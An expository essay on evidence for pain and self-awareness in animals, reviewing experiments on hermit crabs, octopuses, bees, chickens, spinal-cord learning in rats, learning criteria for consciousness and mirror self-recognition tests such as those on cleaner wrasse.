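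Hermit crabs live in empty snail shells for protection and rarely leave one unless another is available. Elwood and Mirjam Appel put some crabs in a preferred kind of shell and others in a less preferred kind, then gave each crab electric shocks of increasing voltage inside its shell. Elwood (2025), in *Changing priorities about protective shelters*, reports that most crabs eventually got out, at an average of 14.99 volts from the less preferred shells and 17.7 volts from the preferred ones. The kind of shell did not affect the voltage at which the crabs first flinched. The flinch therefore looks like a reflex, but the decision to leave depended on the shell the crab was giving up.

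The smell of a predator also affected whether the crabs left their shells. In another experiment, the researchers raised the voltage by one volt every ten seconds, up to 25 volts. When the water smelled of a predator, 41 per cent of the crabs left, compared with 80 per cent when it smelled of a harmless animal and 95 per cent with no added smell.

Weaker shocks affected crabs' behavior even after the shocks ended. Appel and Elwood gave some crabs ten shocks of 8 volts, and most stayed in their shells. Twenty seconds after the last shock, the researchers offered these crabs an empty shell. They approached it sooner than unshocked crabs did, inspected it less and were more likely to move in. Shocked crabs still inspected a new shell less carefully when the researchers offered it a day later, which is longer than any reflex lasts. The shocks seem to have made the crabs value their old shells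 less.

Elwood concludes only that these results are consistent with pain. A system without feelings could in principle compare the factors for staying with those for leaving, and leave when the latter were stronger. Birch and colleagues had only medium confidence that hermit crabs and their close relatives meet the trade-off criterion, even though these experiments are the classic tests of it.

### Octopuses

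Octopuses give some of the clearest examples of wound guarding. In an experiment that Schnell and colleagues describe, researchers crushed one arm on each of several algae octopuses. Every injured octopus held the wound in its beak for at least ten minutes. Six hours later, three of the five had wrapped neighbouring arms around it. Uninjured octopuses showed neither behaviour.

The neurobiologist Robyn Crook tested whether octopuses mind being injured, using a method developed for rodents. According to *“Bedside-to-Bench” Behavioral Outcomes in Animal Models of Pain*, rodents avoid a chamber where they were confined with an injection of acid or formalin. Crook let pygmy octopuses explore a tank with a spotted chamber at one end and a striped chamber at the other, and noted which one each octopus preferred. She then injected dilute acetic acid under the skin of one arm and shut the octopus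 in its preferred chamber for 20 minutes. When these octopuses could choose again, they avoided that chamber. Octopuses injected with only salt water did not change their preference.

Crook also tested relief by giving some octopuses lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, after the acid and then keeping them for 20 minutes in the chamber they had liked less. Later they preferred that chamber. Lidocaine produced no such preference in octopuses that had not received acid, so the octopuses given acid weren't just enjoying the drug. They also groomed the injected spot until they had removed a patch of skin, and lidocaine stopped the grooming. Recordings showed that the arm nerves were highly active after the acid and inactive after the anaesthetic.

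This is impressive evidence, but each group contained only seven or eight animals. Schnell and colleagues also point out that Crook had no group that received acid, then salt water instead of lidocaine, before spending time in the less popular chamber. The octopuses may therefore have chosen the lidocaine chamber because the acid had hurt them in the other one, without valuing relief at all. Even so, they would have learned to avoid a place because of something that had happened to their bodies there. Birch and colleagues had high confidence that octopuses value an anaesthetic when injured, and the updated review lowers this to medium.

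Injured squid do not tend their wounds, even when they can reach them. But after an injury, their nerves become more sensitive on both sides of the body, and they react more strongly to touch and to visual threats. Squid may not sense precisely where an injury is, in which case tending the wound would be a poor test of whether they feel anything.

### Bees

Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022), in *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, tested 41 bees in an arena with four feeders. One pair of feeders always held a 40 per cent sugar solution. The second pair, which was a different colour, held 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent, depending on the group of bees. They first let the bees feed with all four feeders at room temperature, then heated the first pair to 55 °C.

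When all the feeders were equally sweet, heating some of them reduced the bees' share of feeding there from half to about 30 per cent. But the weaker the sugar at the cool feeders, the more willing the bees were to feed at the hot ones. Over successive trips they landed less often on feeders without drinking, which suggests that they had learned what each colour meant. They were comparing remembered heat with remembered sugar, which requires the brain. The trade-off was statistically significant, but not by a wide margin (p = 0.039), so a larger replication would be valuable.

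By contrast, *In search of evidence for the experience of pain in honeybees* (Groening, Venini and Srinivasan, 2017) found no evidence that injured honeybees medicate themselves. The researchers ran two experiments with 540 bees each. In one, they crimped a metal clip around a hind leg of half the bees. In the other, they cut off the end of a middle leg. For four days the bees could drink plain sugar solution or sugar solution with morphine. Injured and uninjured bees both took about 30 per cent of their drink from the morphine feeder. Bees that had lost part of a leg drank more morphine than uninjured bees, but only because they drank more altogether, perhaps to fuel an immune response.

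If the injuries hurt and morphine relieved the pain, injured bees should have shifted towards the morphine, so the result is some evidence against pain in honeybees. It isn't strong evidence, because the clips may have been too gentle to hurt, and bees in more than half of the cages lost them. Morphine also tastes bitter, and it may not relieve whatever bees feel after an injury. Morphine injections do make honeybees less likely to sting when shocked, but that could happen without pain relief.

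Groening and colleagues noted in 2017 that nobody had reported prolonged wound grooming in bees. Researchers have since found something like it, and *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees* describes the behaviour as depending on the brain. With this result, the researchers count bees and their relatives as meeting five of the eight criteria. The review *Honeybee Sentience* is more cautious and treats wound grooming as a protective reflex that does not settle whether the bee feels pain.

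### Hunger

Most of this research, including the eight criteria, concerns pain. Evidence that hens feel pain makes it more likely that they feel hunger, since a brain that can make an injury unpleasant presumably has some of what it needs to make an empty stomach unpleasant. But a hen could feel pain without feeling hunger, so researchers need to test for hunger separately.

Farmers keep broiler breeders, the parents of meat chickens, on short rations much like the hen's throughout the production cycle. If the birds ate as much as they wanted, they would become obese, which damages their health and fertility. Arrazola and Torrey (2019), in *Conditioned place avoidance using encapsulated calcium propionate as an appetite suppressant*, report that these birds often show signs of constant hunger and frustration, and never seem full.

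One proposed remedy is to add calcium propionate to the feed, which makes chickens eat less. But a bird may eat less because it is satisfied, because the food tastes bad or because its gut hurts. To find out why, Arrazola and Torrey trained 24 young breeders for 90 minutes a day in a red or a blue place. Each bird swallowed two pills, containing either calcium propionate or ordinary feed, and then ate a 20-gram meal. The birds came to avoid the colour paired with calcium propionate. So eating less does not show that a bird has stopped being hungry, and the treatment may have replaced one bad state with another.

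The experiment was about the suppressant, but its method could also be used to study hunger. Eating more when food is short is weak evidence that an animal feels hungry, because it could regulate its energy without feeling anything. Better evidence would be animals avoiding a place where they had been hungry, or accepting some other disadvantage to get food.

Even then, other explanations are possible. In one study that Schnell and colleagues discuss, hungry cuttlefish needed a stronger imitation of a predator's approach before they fled, at least at one of the two frequencies that the researchers used. The cuttlefish may have been weighing hunger against danger, or hunger may have dulled their ability to detect the danger, as it does in a nematode worm. A better test would keep the animal's hunger the same and vary the quality of the food, as Gibbons and colleagues did with sugar.

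Hunger can also hide pain. Knowledge Scotland's *Evidence of pain in broiler chickens* describes a test in which birds had to choose between eating and sitting. On one side of the pen, small pegs in the floor let them eat but not sit, and on the other side they could sit but not eat. A lame bird that stands at the trough may be in pain but too hungry to sit down. Similarly, a keeper who sees a hen with a broken bone walk to the trough can't conclude that the bone has stopped hurting.

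### The sceptics' case

The traditional argument against pain in fish is that they have no neocortex, the layered outer part of the mammalian brain, which is involved in human pain. On this view, fish have nociception and reflexes but no pain. The same argument would also rule out pain in insects and crabs.

Birds have no neocortex either, which is a problem for the argument that fish cannot feel pain because they lack one. *Sensitive or sentient* notes that other structures in the bird brain seem to take over the neocortex's functions, and that denying pain to all these animals would conflict with common sense. A sceptic can accept that conflict, or can reply that the forebrains of birds do the work of a cortex and those of fish do not. The second reply makes the argument depend on what the fish's brain does, not just on its lack of a neocortex. Jason Schukraft of the research organisation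 Rethink Priorities adds that new evidence suggests even human consciousness may not require a neocortex. This claim is disputed, but it weakens an argument that needs the neocortex to be indispensable.

Arshavsky, cited in Sinmez, van den Hoven and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* (2026), argues that behaviour alone can't show that an animal is conscious, and that we also need to understand the mechanisms in its brain. Sinmez and colleagues agree that similar behaviour does not establish similar experience, and note that artificial systems can learn and adapt, which doesn't show that they feel. But they think behaviour can still count as evidence of consciousness when other biological evidence supports it.

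Schukraft replies that we also rely on behaviour to tell when other people are in pain. When someone cries out and bandages a cut, the best explanation is that the cut hurts. The same reasoning works for a hen, but it is weaker for animals less like us. We share much of our brain structure with other mammals and less with birds and fish. The nervous systems of crabs and octopuses evolved largely separately from ours, so a sceptic can more easily suppose that similar behaviour has a different cause.

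Trying to replicate the prawn experiment, Puri and Faulkes (2010) brushed irritants onto the antennae of three other crustacean species and saw no extra grooming or rubbing. Elwood argues that this wasn't a real replication because each analysis had 17 to 24 animals, compared with 144 prawns in the original experiment, and because the study used a different acid and statistical tests that did not suit the design. These criticisms are reasonable, though Elwood worked on the original experiment. Other studies support him. Barr and Elwood (2024), in *Effects of Acetic Acid and Morphine in Shore Crabs, Carcinus maenas*, found that crabs with acid in one leg rubbed that leg, held it off the floor and sometimes shed it.

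In the same study, morphine did not reduce any of these behaviours. Earlier reports that morphine relieves pain in crustaceans seem to have been mistaken, because the drug makes crabs less inclined to move. Elwood accepts that researchers would have counted a positive result as evidence of pain, so the negative result may weaken the case for pain, but he points out that an animal might control pain with chemicals other than opioids. In 2021 Birch and colleagues had very high confidence that true crabs meet the painkiller criterion. If that judgement were wrong, true crabs would meet four criteria instead of five, and the evidence for them would drop from strong to substantial.

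The criteria may be too easy to pass. Birch and colleagues found no criterion that any group of cephalopods or decapods clearly failed. *Why Protect Decapod Crustaceans Used as Models in Biomedical Research* uses a different list of 17 criteria and reports that decapods meet all 14 that researchers have tested in them. A test that every animal passes can't tell feeling animals from unfeeling ones. Birch and colleagues reply that they chose these groups because they already seemed likely to be sentient, and that jellyfish might well fail. This is plausible, but the criteria would be more convincing if researchers tested animals that most people think feel nothing and those animals failed. The criteria also overlap. An animal's response to a painkiller can help it meet two of them, so counting criteria may overstate how much independent evidence there is.

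### Grading the evidence

The table shows how many of the eight criteria each group meets. For cephalopods and decapods, it counts only the criteria on which the reviewers had high or very high confidence.

| Animals | Criteria met | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | 6 | Schnell and colleagues |
| Cuttlefish | 4 | Schnell and colleagues |
| Squid | 4 | Schnell and colleagues |
| Nautiluses | 1 | Schnell and colleagues |
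| True crabs | 5 | Birch and colleagues |
| Hermit crabs and relatives | 3 | Birch and colleagues |
| Clawed lobsters and crayfish | 3 | Birch and colleagues |
| Spiny lobsters | 2 | Birch and colleagues |
| Bees and relatives | 5 | *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees* |

Schnell and colleagues say in their abstract that octopuses meet seven criteria, but in their discussion they say six. Six is more consistent with their lower confidence about whether octopuses value pain relief.

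The number of criteria each group meets depends partly on how much scientists have studied it. They have studied octopuses and true crabs extensively but nautiluses very little, so the nautilus's single criterion reflects the lack of research more than the animal itself. Bees and true crabs are not necessarily equally likely to feel pain, even though they meet the same number of criteria. The count for bees comes from researchers who ran one of the experiments, and honeybees did not choose morphine when offered it.

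The evidence is strongest for mammals, which have all the main parts of the human pain system and respond to injury and painkillers much as people do. Birds come next. They lack a layered cortex, but lame broiler chickens chose a painkiller and moved better with it. Fish have similar nerves, respond to morphine and show changes in behaviour beyond the injured spot. The case for them is weaker mainly because it is less clear which parts of a fish's brain could produce a feeling. The evidence for octopuses is about as good as for fish, although their brains are much less like ours. Pain is a serious possibility in crabs and bees, but experiments have not established it.

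These grades are about whether a kind of animal can feel pain. Sinmez and colleagues treat whether a particular animal is in pain now as a separate question. They cite a review of 20 scales for judging pain in farm animals, which rated the evidence for 13 as low or very low. So the keeper has good reason to think that hens can feel pain, but no reliable scale for measuring how much this one hurts. She will have to look at several signs together, such as how the hen moves, whether it favours its injured side and whether a painkiller changes either.

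## What learning shows about feeling

The lame chickens that chose a drugged feed had to learn which colour went with the drug. Many scientists think that this sort of learning is better evidence of feeling than a flinch. An animal that remembered the pain of a thorn could weigh it against the berries the next time it was hungry, which a reflex can't do. If feelings evolved to guide later choices in this way, animals that learn from harm probably have them.

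This argument works only for learning that needs feeling, and a lot of learning doesn't. In *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, Mason and Lavery (2022) looked for responses that occur where feeling is very probably absent. They considered plants and single-celled organisms, spinal cords cut off from the brain, mammals and birds whose forebrains have been removed, and people who are asleep, anaesthetised or unaware of a stimulus. They argue that if any of these can learn something, a fish's ability to learn it is poor evidence that the fish feels pain.

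### Simple learning

In habituation, a response fades when a harmless stimulus is repeated. The mimosa plant folds its leaves when touched. After repeated drops of water, it stops responding to the drops but still folds its leaves at the touch of a finger, so it hasn't just run out of energy.

In classical conditioning, one event comes to signal another. *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, jerks backwards when it gets a shock. After researchers paired shocks with a vibration, it jerked at the vibration alone. Decerebrate cats slowly learned which of two tones came before a shock, and when the experimenters swapped the tones, they learned the new pattern too. People can learn such links while asleep. *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness* (Birch 2019) describes an experiment in which people learned to respond to a picture that came before a shock, although the picture appeared too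 briefly for them to notice.

In instrumental learning, the animal's own behaviour brings about the event, as when a rat presses a bar and gets food. This looks more like evidence of feeling, because the animal seems to act to get or avoid something. For a long time, most psychologists thought instrumental learning required a brain.

### Rats with severed spinal cords

The psychologist James Grau and his colleagues tested this assumption on rats whose spinal cords they had cut, so that no signal from the hind legs could reach the brain. *Instrumental Learning Within the Spinal Cord* (Grau, Barstow and Joynes, 1998) reports the first results, and *Impact of Behavioral Control on the Processing of Nociceptive Stimulation* (Grau, Huie and colleagues, 2012) describes the method in detail.

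Each rat rested in a tube with its hind legs hanging down and an electrode taped to one paw. When the leg hung low enough for the electrode to touch salt water, a computer shocked a muscle in the leg. The shock bent the leg, which lifted the electrode out of the water and ended the shock. Each of these "master" rats had a "yoked" partner that received the same shocks at the same moments, whatever the position of its own leg.

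Other researchers had already found that master rats kept their legs out of the water more than yoked rats did, but critics pointed out that machines incapable of learning would show the same difference. A master rat gets a shock whenever its leg drops, and the shock lifts the leg. A yoked rat gets a shock only when its partner does, so its leg may drop just after one shock and stay in the water until the next.

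Grau's team therefore measured how long the leg stayed up each time. For each minute of the session, they used this formula:

response duration = (60 seconds − time in the water) ÷ (number of lifts + 1)

A machine that only reacted to shocks would lift its leg often but briefly, so it would score low. Over 30 minutes, the master rats held their legs up for longer and longer, and the yoked rats did not. *Sparing of Descending Axons Rescues Interneuron Plasticity in the Lumbar Cord* reports the same result with eight rats in each group, where the masters held their legs up for about 37 seconds on average.

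When the researchers later let every rat control its own shocks, the former masters learned faster than rats that had never had a shock. The formerly yoked rats failed to learn at all, although their legs responded more often than the other rats' legs. An observer might well say that an intact rat behaving like this had given up. Six minutes of shocks unrelated to leg position could block learning for up to 48 hours.

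Severed spinal cords also show learning effects that psychologists usually explain by attention. Grau, Hudson and colleagues (2024), in *Updating perspectives on spinal cord function*, describe cords that learned less about a signal if it was already familiar or if a more noticeable one accompanied it. Work on mice has begun to identify the cells involved in spinal learning. RIKEN's *Brainless memory makes the spinal cord smarter than previously thought* describes one group of spinal neurons that a mouse needs to learn a new leg position and another that it needs to recall it later. When the researchers stimulated the recall neurons, the legs returned to the learned position 80 per cent faster, according to Medical Xpress (2024).

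Given these results, we can't infer that a stimulus hurt an animal just because the animal learned to avoid it, even if it relearned the response faster the next time. Shriver (2006) notes in *Minding Mammals* that headless cockroaches can also learn to hold their legs clear of an electrified liquid.

The inference from Grau's rats depends on the assumption that a severed spinal cord feels nothing. People with severed cords say that injuries below the cut don't hurt, but their brains produce these reports, and a cord that had feelings could not produce such a report. Mason and Lavery acknowledge their assumption that animals with brains need those brains to feel, which few scientists would dispute.

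### What the cord could not learn

The rats' legs learned only to do more of what the shock already made them do. Grau and colleagues say that the same shock could not have taught a leg to stretch, and that various rewards could not have taught it to bend. Starting each shock a tenth of a second late prevented learning, but ending it late made no difference, so the legs weren't learning to escape the shock. Grau's team thinks that the position of the leg became a signal for the shock, much as the vibration did for *Paramecium*.

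For this reason the researchers call what the cord does instrumental learning but not operant learning. In operant learning, an animal learns an action outside its built-in response, and many different rewards could teach it that action. For example, a hen might learn to peck a blue disc for grain when it could equally have learned to pull a string.

Operant learning without feeling is much harder to find. Decerebrate rats failed to learn to climb onto a platform to escape a tank of water, but rats that had lost only the cortex succeeded. People can learn when to press a button for money from pictures they don't consciously see. However, some attempts to repeat this have failed, and the experimenters had already told participants to press the button. Former opioid addicts pressed a lever for doses of morphine too small for them to feel. An unfelt reward can keep a person working, but Mason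 and Lavery found no clear case in which unfelt rewards alone had taught anyone a complex new action.

This may be partly because the experiments are hard to do. Decerebrate animals do little on their own, so a researcher has few actions to reward.

### When the signal ends before the event

In trace conditioning, a form of classical conditioning, the signal stops before the event begins, so the learner has to retain some trace of it. In delay conditioning, the usual form, the signal is still present when the event starts.

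*Classical Conditioning and Brain Systems* (Clark and Squire, 1998) compared delay and trace conditioning. Volunteers heard a tone and then felt a puff of air in the eye, and the researchers recorded whether they learned to blink at the tone. In the trace version, the tone ended half a second or a full second before the puff. Amnesic patients with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain needed for remembering facts and events, learned the delay version at a normal rate but failed to learn the trace version. Among healthy volunteers, awareness of how the tone and the puff were related made no difference to delay learning, but only those who had noticed the relationship learned the trace version.

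The amnesic groups had only four patients each, according to slides on a Northwestern University website. A follow-up with healthy volunteers gave some support. A distracting task that kept them from noticing the relationship disrupted trace learning but not delay learning, and explaining the relationship beforehand improved trace learning.

Other researchers doubted that delay learning happens without awareness. *In the Blink of an Eye* recounts Peter Lovibond and David Shanks's argument that the studies had measured awareness poorly and so underestimated it. *Awareness is necessary for differential trace and delay eyeblink conditioning in humans* reports two experiments that followed Clark and Squire's procedure, in which only volunteers who were aware of the relationship learned either version. If that is right, awareness matters for this learning with or without the gap.

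Some findings weaken the link between trace conditioning and awareness. Decerebrate guinea pigs and sleeping people have shown trace conditioning, and some people have acquired it from signals they didn't consciously perceive.

Even if Clark and Squire were right, we could infer little about pain from their result. The volunteers who failed to learn presumably heard the tone and felt the puff, but did not know that one followed the other. In *Animal Pain*, the philosopher Colin Allen (2004) partly connects this kind of learning to feeling by suggesting that nobody can notice how two events are related in time without being conscious of both. That is plausible for people, but an animal's brain might link the events in another way.

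A gap may matter more when an animal has to remember something and then act on it. People with blindsight can shape a hand to fit an object they say they can't see, but not if they have to wait two seconds after it appears. Mason and Lavery therefore consider tasks that depend on this kind of short-term memory more promising evidence than trace conditioning in general.

### Unlimited associative learning

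The researchers Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka propose looking for a package of learning abilities. They model this approach on research into the origin of life. Biologists disagree about what life is but largely agree on a list of capacities, such as metabolism, growth and reproduction, that together are enough for life. The chemist Tibor Gánti looked for a single property that would require all of them, and settled on heredity that can vary without practical limit.

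Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, give a similar list of eight capacities for consciousness. A being that has all eight:

- makes information available throughout its mind;
- joins features into objects;
- attends to some things and ignores others;
- represents the world and its own body;
- connects information over time;
- evaluates what happens;
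- acts through a body;
- distinguishes itself from everything else.

They then argue that one kind of learning requires all eight. It has five features:

1. The signal can be a combination, such as a black-and-yellow object that buzzes and has a certain smell.
2. The signal can be new to the animal, with no built-in response attached to it.
3. A signal that the animal has learned can teach it about a further signal, and so on in long chains. Psychologists call this second-order conditioning.
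4. There can be a gap between the signal and the event.
5. The animal can quickly change the value it gives to something, for instance when a predator moves in near a good source of food.

An animal with all five could never run out of new links to learn in its lifetime, which is why this learning is called unlimited. The argument that it needs the eight capacities is informal. To learn about the buzzing object, for example, an animal has to join its colour to its sound and pick it out from the background. To learn from its own actions, it has to distinguish sensations caused by its own movements from those that come from outside. This is a very basic awareness of self. *The evolutionary origins of the Global Neuronal Workspace in vertebrates* explains that Ginsburg and Jablonka don't think this kind of consciousness requires an animal to think about its own mind. Someone who holds a higher-order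 theory would dispute that.

Researchers have found second-order conditioning, trace conditioning and learning about new combinations in rats, rabbits, pigeons and goldfish. Honeybees and fruit flies can learn about new visual combinations and show second-order conditioning with smells. Ginsburg and Jablonka conjecture that most vertebrates have the full set of learning abilities, along with octopuses, squid, cuttlefish and some insects and their relatives. They think sea slugs and nematode worms probably lack it. Having the full set counts as evidence of consciousness, but a sea slug without it might still be conscious.

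Birch had raised two objections before their joint paper. One is that researchers have tested the features separately. A honeybee that learns visual patterns and forms chains of smells may be unable to form chains of new combinations, and nobody has checked. The separate results are weaker evidence because people can show some of the features without awareness.

His other, more basic objection is that nobody has tested whether people need to be conscious to learn in this way. No experiment has shown the full set of learning abilities working on signals that people don't perceive, but hardly anyone has looked. Grau's rats fall well short of showing this, since their legs learned about a simple shock that already triggered a reflex. Psychologists might find unconscious learning of this kind as soon as they try, or they might find that second-order conditioning alone needs consciousness, in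 which case many more animals would pass.

Ginsburg and Jablonka's proposal is also about consciousness in general, not specifically about experiences that feel good or bad. Mason and Lavery stress that evidence of conscious sight is not evidence of pain, since people can lose either and keep the other. The capacity to evaluate, which is on Ginsburg and Jablonka's list, is more relevant to pain. But a brain could in principle rate events as good or bad without feeling anything good or bad, as the experiment with tiny doses of morphine suggests.

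### Which learning bears on pain

Carruthers wrote that an animal can learn to avoid harm without conscious pain, because it only needs to tell harmful stimuli from harmless ones. In his reply, Allen thinks Grau's rats show that this is true of simple learning, and that philosophers have been too quick to say that pain exists to teach animals to avoid danger.

But he thinks Carruthers overlooked how varied learning is. How much something hurts corresponds only loosely to how much damage it does. People look back on a pain, judge whether what they gained was worth it, and act differently the next time. An animal that did this would have to compare one pain with another, not just detect damaged tissue. If the best explanation of what it learned were that it had noticed how its experiences were related, that would be strong evidence that it had experiences.

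Allen doesn't commit himself to a higher-order theory, though this may sound like one. He points out that people's descriptions of what they did are good evidence that they did it, although they could have done it without being able to describe it. In the same way, an ability to compare pains could be evidence of pain without being what makes pain felt, so an animal that lacked the ability might still be in pain.

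Shriver connects Allen's idea with learning to avoid a place. Rats normally prefer the dark. Perry Fuchs and his team made one paw of each rat abnormally sensitive, then applied a painful stimulus to that paw whenever the rat was in the dark half of a chamber and to the normal paw whenever it was in the light half. The rats began to spend much more time in the light. After the researchers damaged the anterior cingulate cortex, a region towards the front of the brain, the rats largely went back to the dark, although they still jerked the paw away. People with damage to the same region, like the patients on morphine, say they feel pain but no longer mind it.

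In another experiment, chemically exciting this region made rats avoid a place even though nothing had hurt them there. Blocking its activity stopped them from learning to avoid a place where they had been hurt. So the learning in rats depends on a region that seems to make pain unpleasant in people, while the reflex depends on a different part of the nervous system.

This is better evidence than the avoidance alone. A single-celled organism can learn to avoid bright spots where it has received shocks, and Grau and colleagues suggest that a rat may stay out of a dark chamber simply because it has learned to fear the dark, which would be mostly classical conditioning. Birds have no anterior cingulate cortex, so researchers would have to find out which part of a hen's brain, if any, serves the same function.

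### How much each kind of learning counts

The table runs from the weakest evidence of feeling to the strongest.

| Kind of learning | Where it occurs without any likely feeling | Weight as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Plants, severed spinal cords | None |
| Classical conditioning with a simple signal | Single-celled organisms, severed cords, sleeping people | Almost none |
| Instrumental learning that adjusts a reflex | Severed cords, decerebrate animals | Almost none |
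| Trace conditioning | Sleeping people, decerebrate guinea pigs | Slight |
| Avoiding a place | Single-celled organisms, in a simple form | Slight alone, moderate if the animal gives up something it prefers and the learning depends on brain regions that make pain unpleasant |
| Operant learning of a new action | No clear case | Moderate |
| Comparing past pains and rewards, and revising choices when their value changes | No clear case | Fairly strong |
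| The full package of unlimited associative learning | No known case, but researchers have hardly looked | Potentially strong for consciousness in general, less direct for pain |

The order of the last three rows is open to dispute. Unlimited associative learning demands the most of an animal, but nobody has shown all of its components in any one species, whereas experiments have shown that rats, monkeys and bumblebees can weigh harm against reward.

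On this ranking, the lame chickens' choice of feed is slightly weaker evidence than it first seemed. Animals can learn to avoid a flavour that is followed by sickness even if they are under anaesthetic when the sickness begins, so learning about food doesn't always depend on feeling its effects. The chickens went further, because they learned to seek out a feed. But in a stricter test, the birds would have to learn a new action to get the drug, such as pecking a disc, and researchers would then check whether they stopped once their legs had healed.

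## Evidence of self-awareness in animals

The learning that Ginsburg and Jablonka describe needs only a minimal self, enough for an animal to tell its own movements from things that happen to it. To find out whether some animals have more, researchers put marked animals in front of a mirror, let animals decline questions they can't answer, and study what animals remember and how they prepare for the future. The mirror test mainly concerns bodily self-awareness, not self-reflection.

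### Gallup's mirror test

In the 1960s the psychologist Gordon Gallup noticed that most animals treat their reflection as another animal. According to *Simian Selves*, a history of the mirror test, he published an experiment on four wild-born chimpanzees in 1970.

Gallup, Anderson and Shillito describe in *The Mirror Test* how Gallup tested whether chimpanzees recognise themselves. Each chimpanzee lived alone for ten days with a full-length mirror outside its cage. At first it displayed at its reflection as if at a stranger, but after a few days it began to groom parts of its body that it could see only in the mirror. Gallup then anaesthetised the chimpanzees and put a red dye, which they could neither smell nor feel, above one eye and on the top of the opposite ear. When they woke, they rarely touched the marks until he brought the mirror back. Then they used it to guide their fingers to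 the marks, and some sniffed their fingers afterwards. Macaque monkeys had the same test, but even after three weeks none used the mirror to explore its own body or find the marks.

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes objected in 1994 that the chimpanzees may have been groggy at first and touched their faces more as the anaesthetic wore off. Later results count strongly against this explanation. Chimpanzees touch a marked eyebrow far more than the unmarked one, their interest is greatest as soon as the mirror appears, and some have passed the test after researchers marked them without anaesthetic.

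Gallup defines self-awareness in its simplest form as "the ability to become the object of your own attention". He argues that an animal that passes the mark test has this ability and can use its own experience to work out what others think and feel. In support, he notes that children begin to use personal pronouns and show embarrassment only after they recognise themselves in mirrors. But most children pass the mark test by the age of two, and they can't reliably tell what another person believes until about four. So a chimpanzee that finds the mark probably knows whose face it is looking at, but may never have thought about its own moods or pains.

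### Who passes, and why failure means little

*Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish* (Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues, 2022) collects the pass rates below. The last column gives a main doubt about each result.

| Animal | Number tested | Passed | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 97 | About 40% | Many individuals fail, especially young ones |
| Orangutan | 6 | Half | Few animals |
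| Gorilla | 15 | About 30% | Several careful studies found no passes |
| Asian elephant | 3 | 1 | A single animal |
| Magpie | 5 | 2 | Later work did not confirm the result |
| Bottlenose dolphin | 4 | All | Dolphins can't touch the mark |
| Cleaner wrasse | 18 | 17 | The fish may feel the mark |

Happy was the elephant that passed the mirror test, and a New York court later considered whether she was a legal person. Browning and Veit list species that failed, including gibbons, macaques, pigs, sea lions, grey parrots and octopuses. Gallup and Anderson (2020), in *Self-Recognition in Animals*, find the evidence convincing only for humans and some great apes. Their doubts are reasonable in the case of magpies. Prior, Schwarz and Güntürkün (2008), in *Mirror-Induced Behavior in the Magpie (Pica pica)*, reported that magpies were the first non-mammals to pass, but *Mirror stimulation in Eurasian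 jays (Garrulus glandarius)* notes that later studies failed to replicate such findings in the crow family.

Failing the mirror test is harder to interpret than passing it. *Mirror self-recognition*, by Anderson and Gallup, describes a study in which only one of 46 chimpanzees aged two to six recognised itself, although older chimpanzees often do. Very few children in rural Kenya pass at ages when most children in industrialised countries do, and nobody concludes that they lack a sense of self.

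Gorillas may fail the mirror test because they avoid looking one another in the eye. This can't be the whole explanation, since two gorillas still failed when angled mirrors made eye contact impossible, although they inspected marks on their wrists with interest. But Koko, a gorilla who grew up among people and learned sign language, touched her marked face almost 50 times in front of a mirror. Other gorillas may have the same ability in an undeveloped form.

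A mirror is also a poor test for animals that rely on smell. Dogs sniff their own urine for longer when researchers have added a new odour to it, and they are less interested in the added odour by itself. That could mean they recognise their own smell, or only that they notice a change in a familiar one.

*Roosters do not warn the bird in the mirror* (Hillemacher, Ocklenburg and colleagues, 2023) reports a self-recognition test based on chickens' natural behaviour. A rooster that sees a hawk tends to call a warning if other chickens are near and to keep quiet if it is alone. The researchers projected a hawk's silhouette onto the ceiling above roosters that were alone, facing another rooster or facing a mirror. The roosters called mostly when they could see another rooster, rather than when they were alone or saw only their reflection. Eighteen of them also took the standard mark test, with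 pink powder as the mark, and all failed.

The roosters may have recognised themselves in the mirror. But as Hillemacher and colleagues explain, roosters also tend to keep quiet in front of unrelated rivals, so they may have mistaken the reflection for a rival. Or they may have found the reflection too odd to treat as a companion, without recognising it as themselves. If they did recognise themselves, the mark test failed to detect it, and may have failed to detect the same ability in other species.

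### The fish that passed

The cleaner wrasse is a small reef fish that eats parasites off the skin of larger fish. Kohda, Hotta and colleagues (2019), in *If a fish can pass the mark test, what are the implications*, put ten of them in separate tanks with mirrors. Seven attacked their reflections at first, but the attacks stopped within a week. Meanwhile, the fish swam upside down and did other odd things in front of the mirror. The researchers then injected a small brown mark resembling a parasite under the throat skin of four fish, where the fish could see it only in the mirror. Three of the four scraped their throats on the bottom of the tank, 37 times in all. None did so after a transparent injection, or when they had the brown mark but a sheet covered the mirror.

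Kohda and colleagues concluded that the fish had met the test's criteria but that this did not make them self-aware. They considered it a double standard to count the same behaviour as self-awareness in an ape but not in a fish.

In *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness*, a reply published alongside the study, de Waal (2019) objected that the injected mark probably irritated the fish. Rhesus monkeys ignore a mark they can only see, but monkeys with surgical implants in their heads have used mirrors to groom around the implants. So an animal that both feels and sees something odd may connect the two when neither would be enough alone. He also pointed out that many fish scrape themselves by habit, whereas chimpanzees explore their bodies in many ways, and he placed the wrasse at about the level of monkeys. Gallup told National Geographic that the fish might instead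 have mistaken its reflection for another fish and scraped its throat to alert that fish to a parasite.

In their 2022 experiments, Kohda and colleagues tested several of these explanations. All 14 new fish scraped a brown mark when they had a mirror, and none did without one. Six fish also received green and blue marks of the same material in the same place, and none scraped those. When the researchers injected the brown material deeper, so that it probably hurt or itched, the fish scraped with or without a mirror. Marked fish that faced each other through glass did not scrape, though they might have if scraping were a signal to other fish. When the researchers moved the mirror to the other end of the tank, the wrasses did not become aggressive again, whereas macaques that had got used to a mirror did after a similar move.

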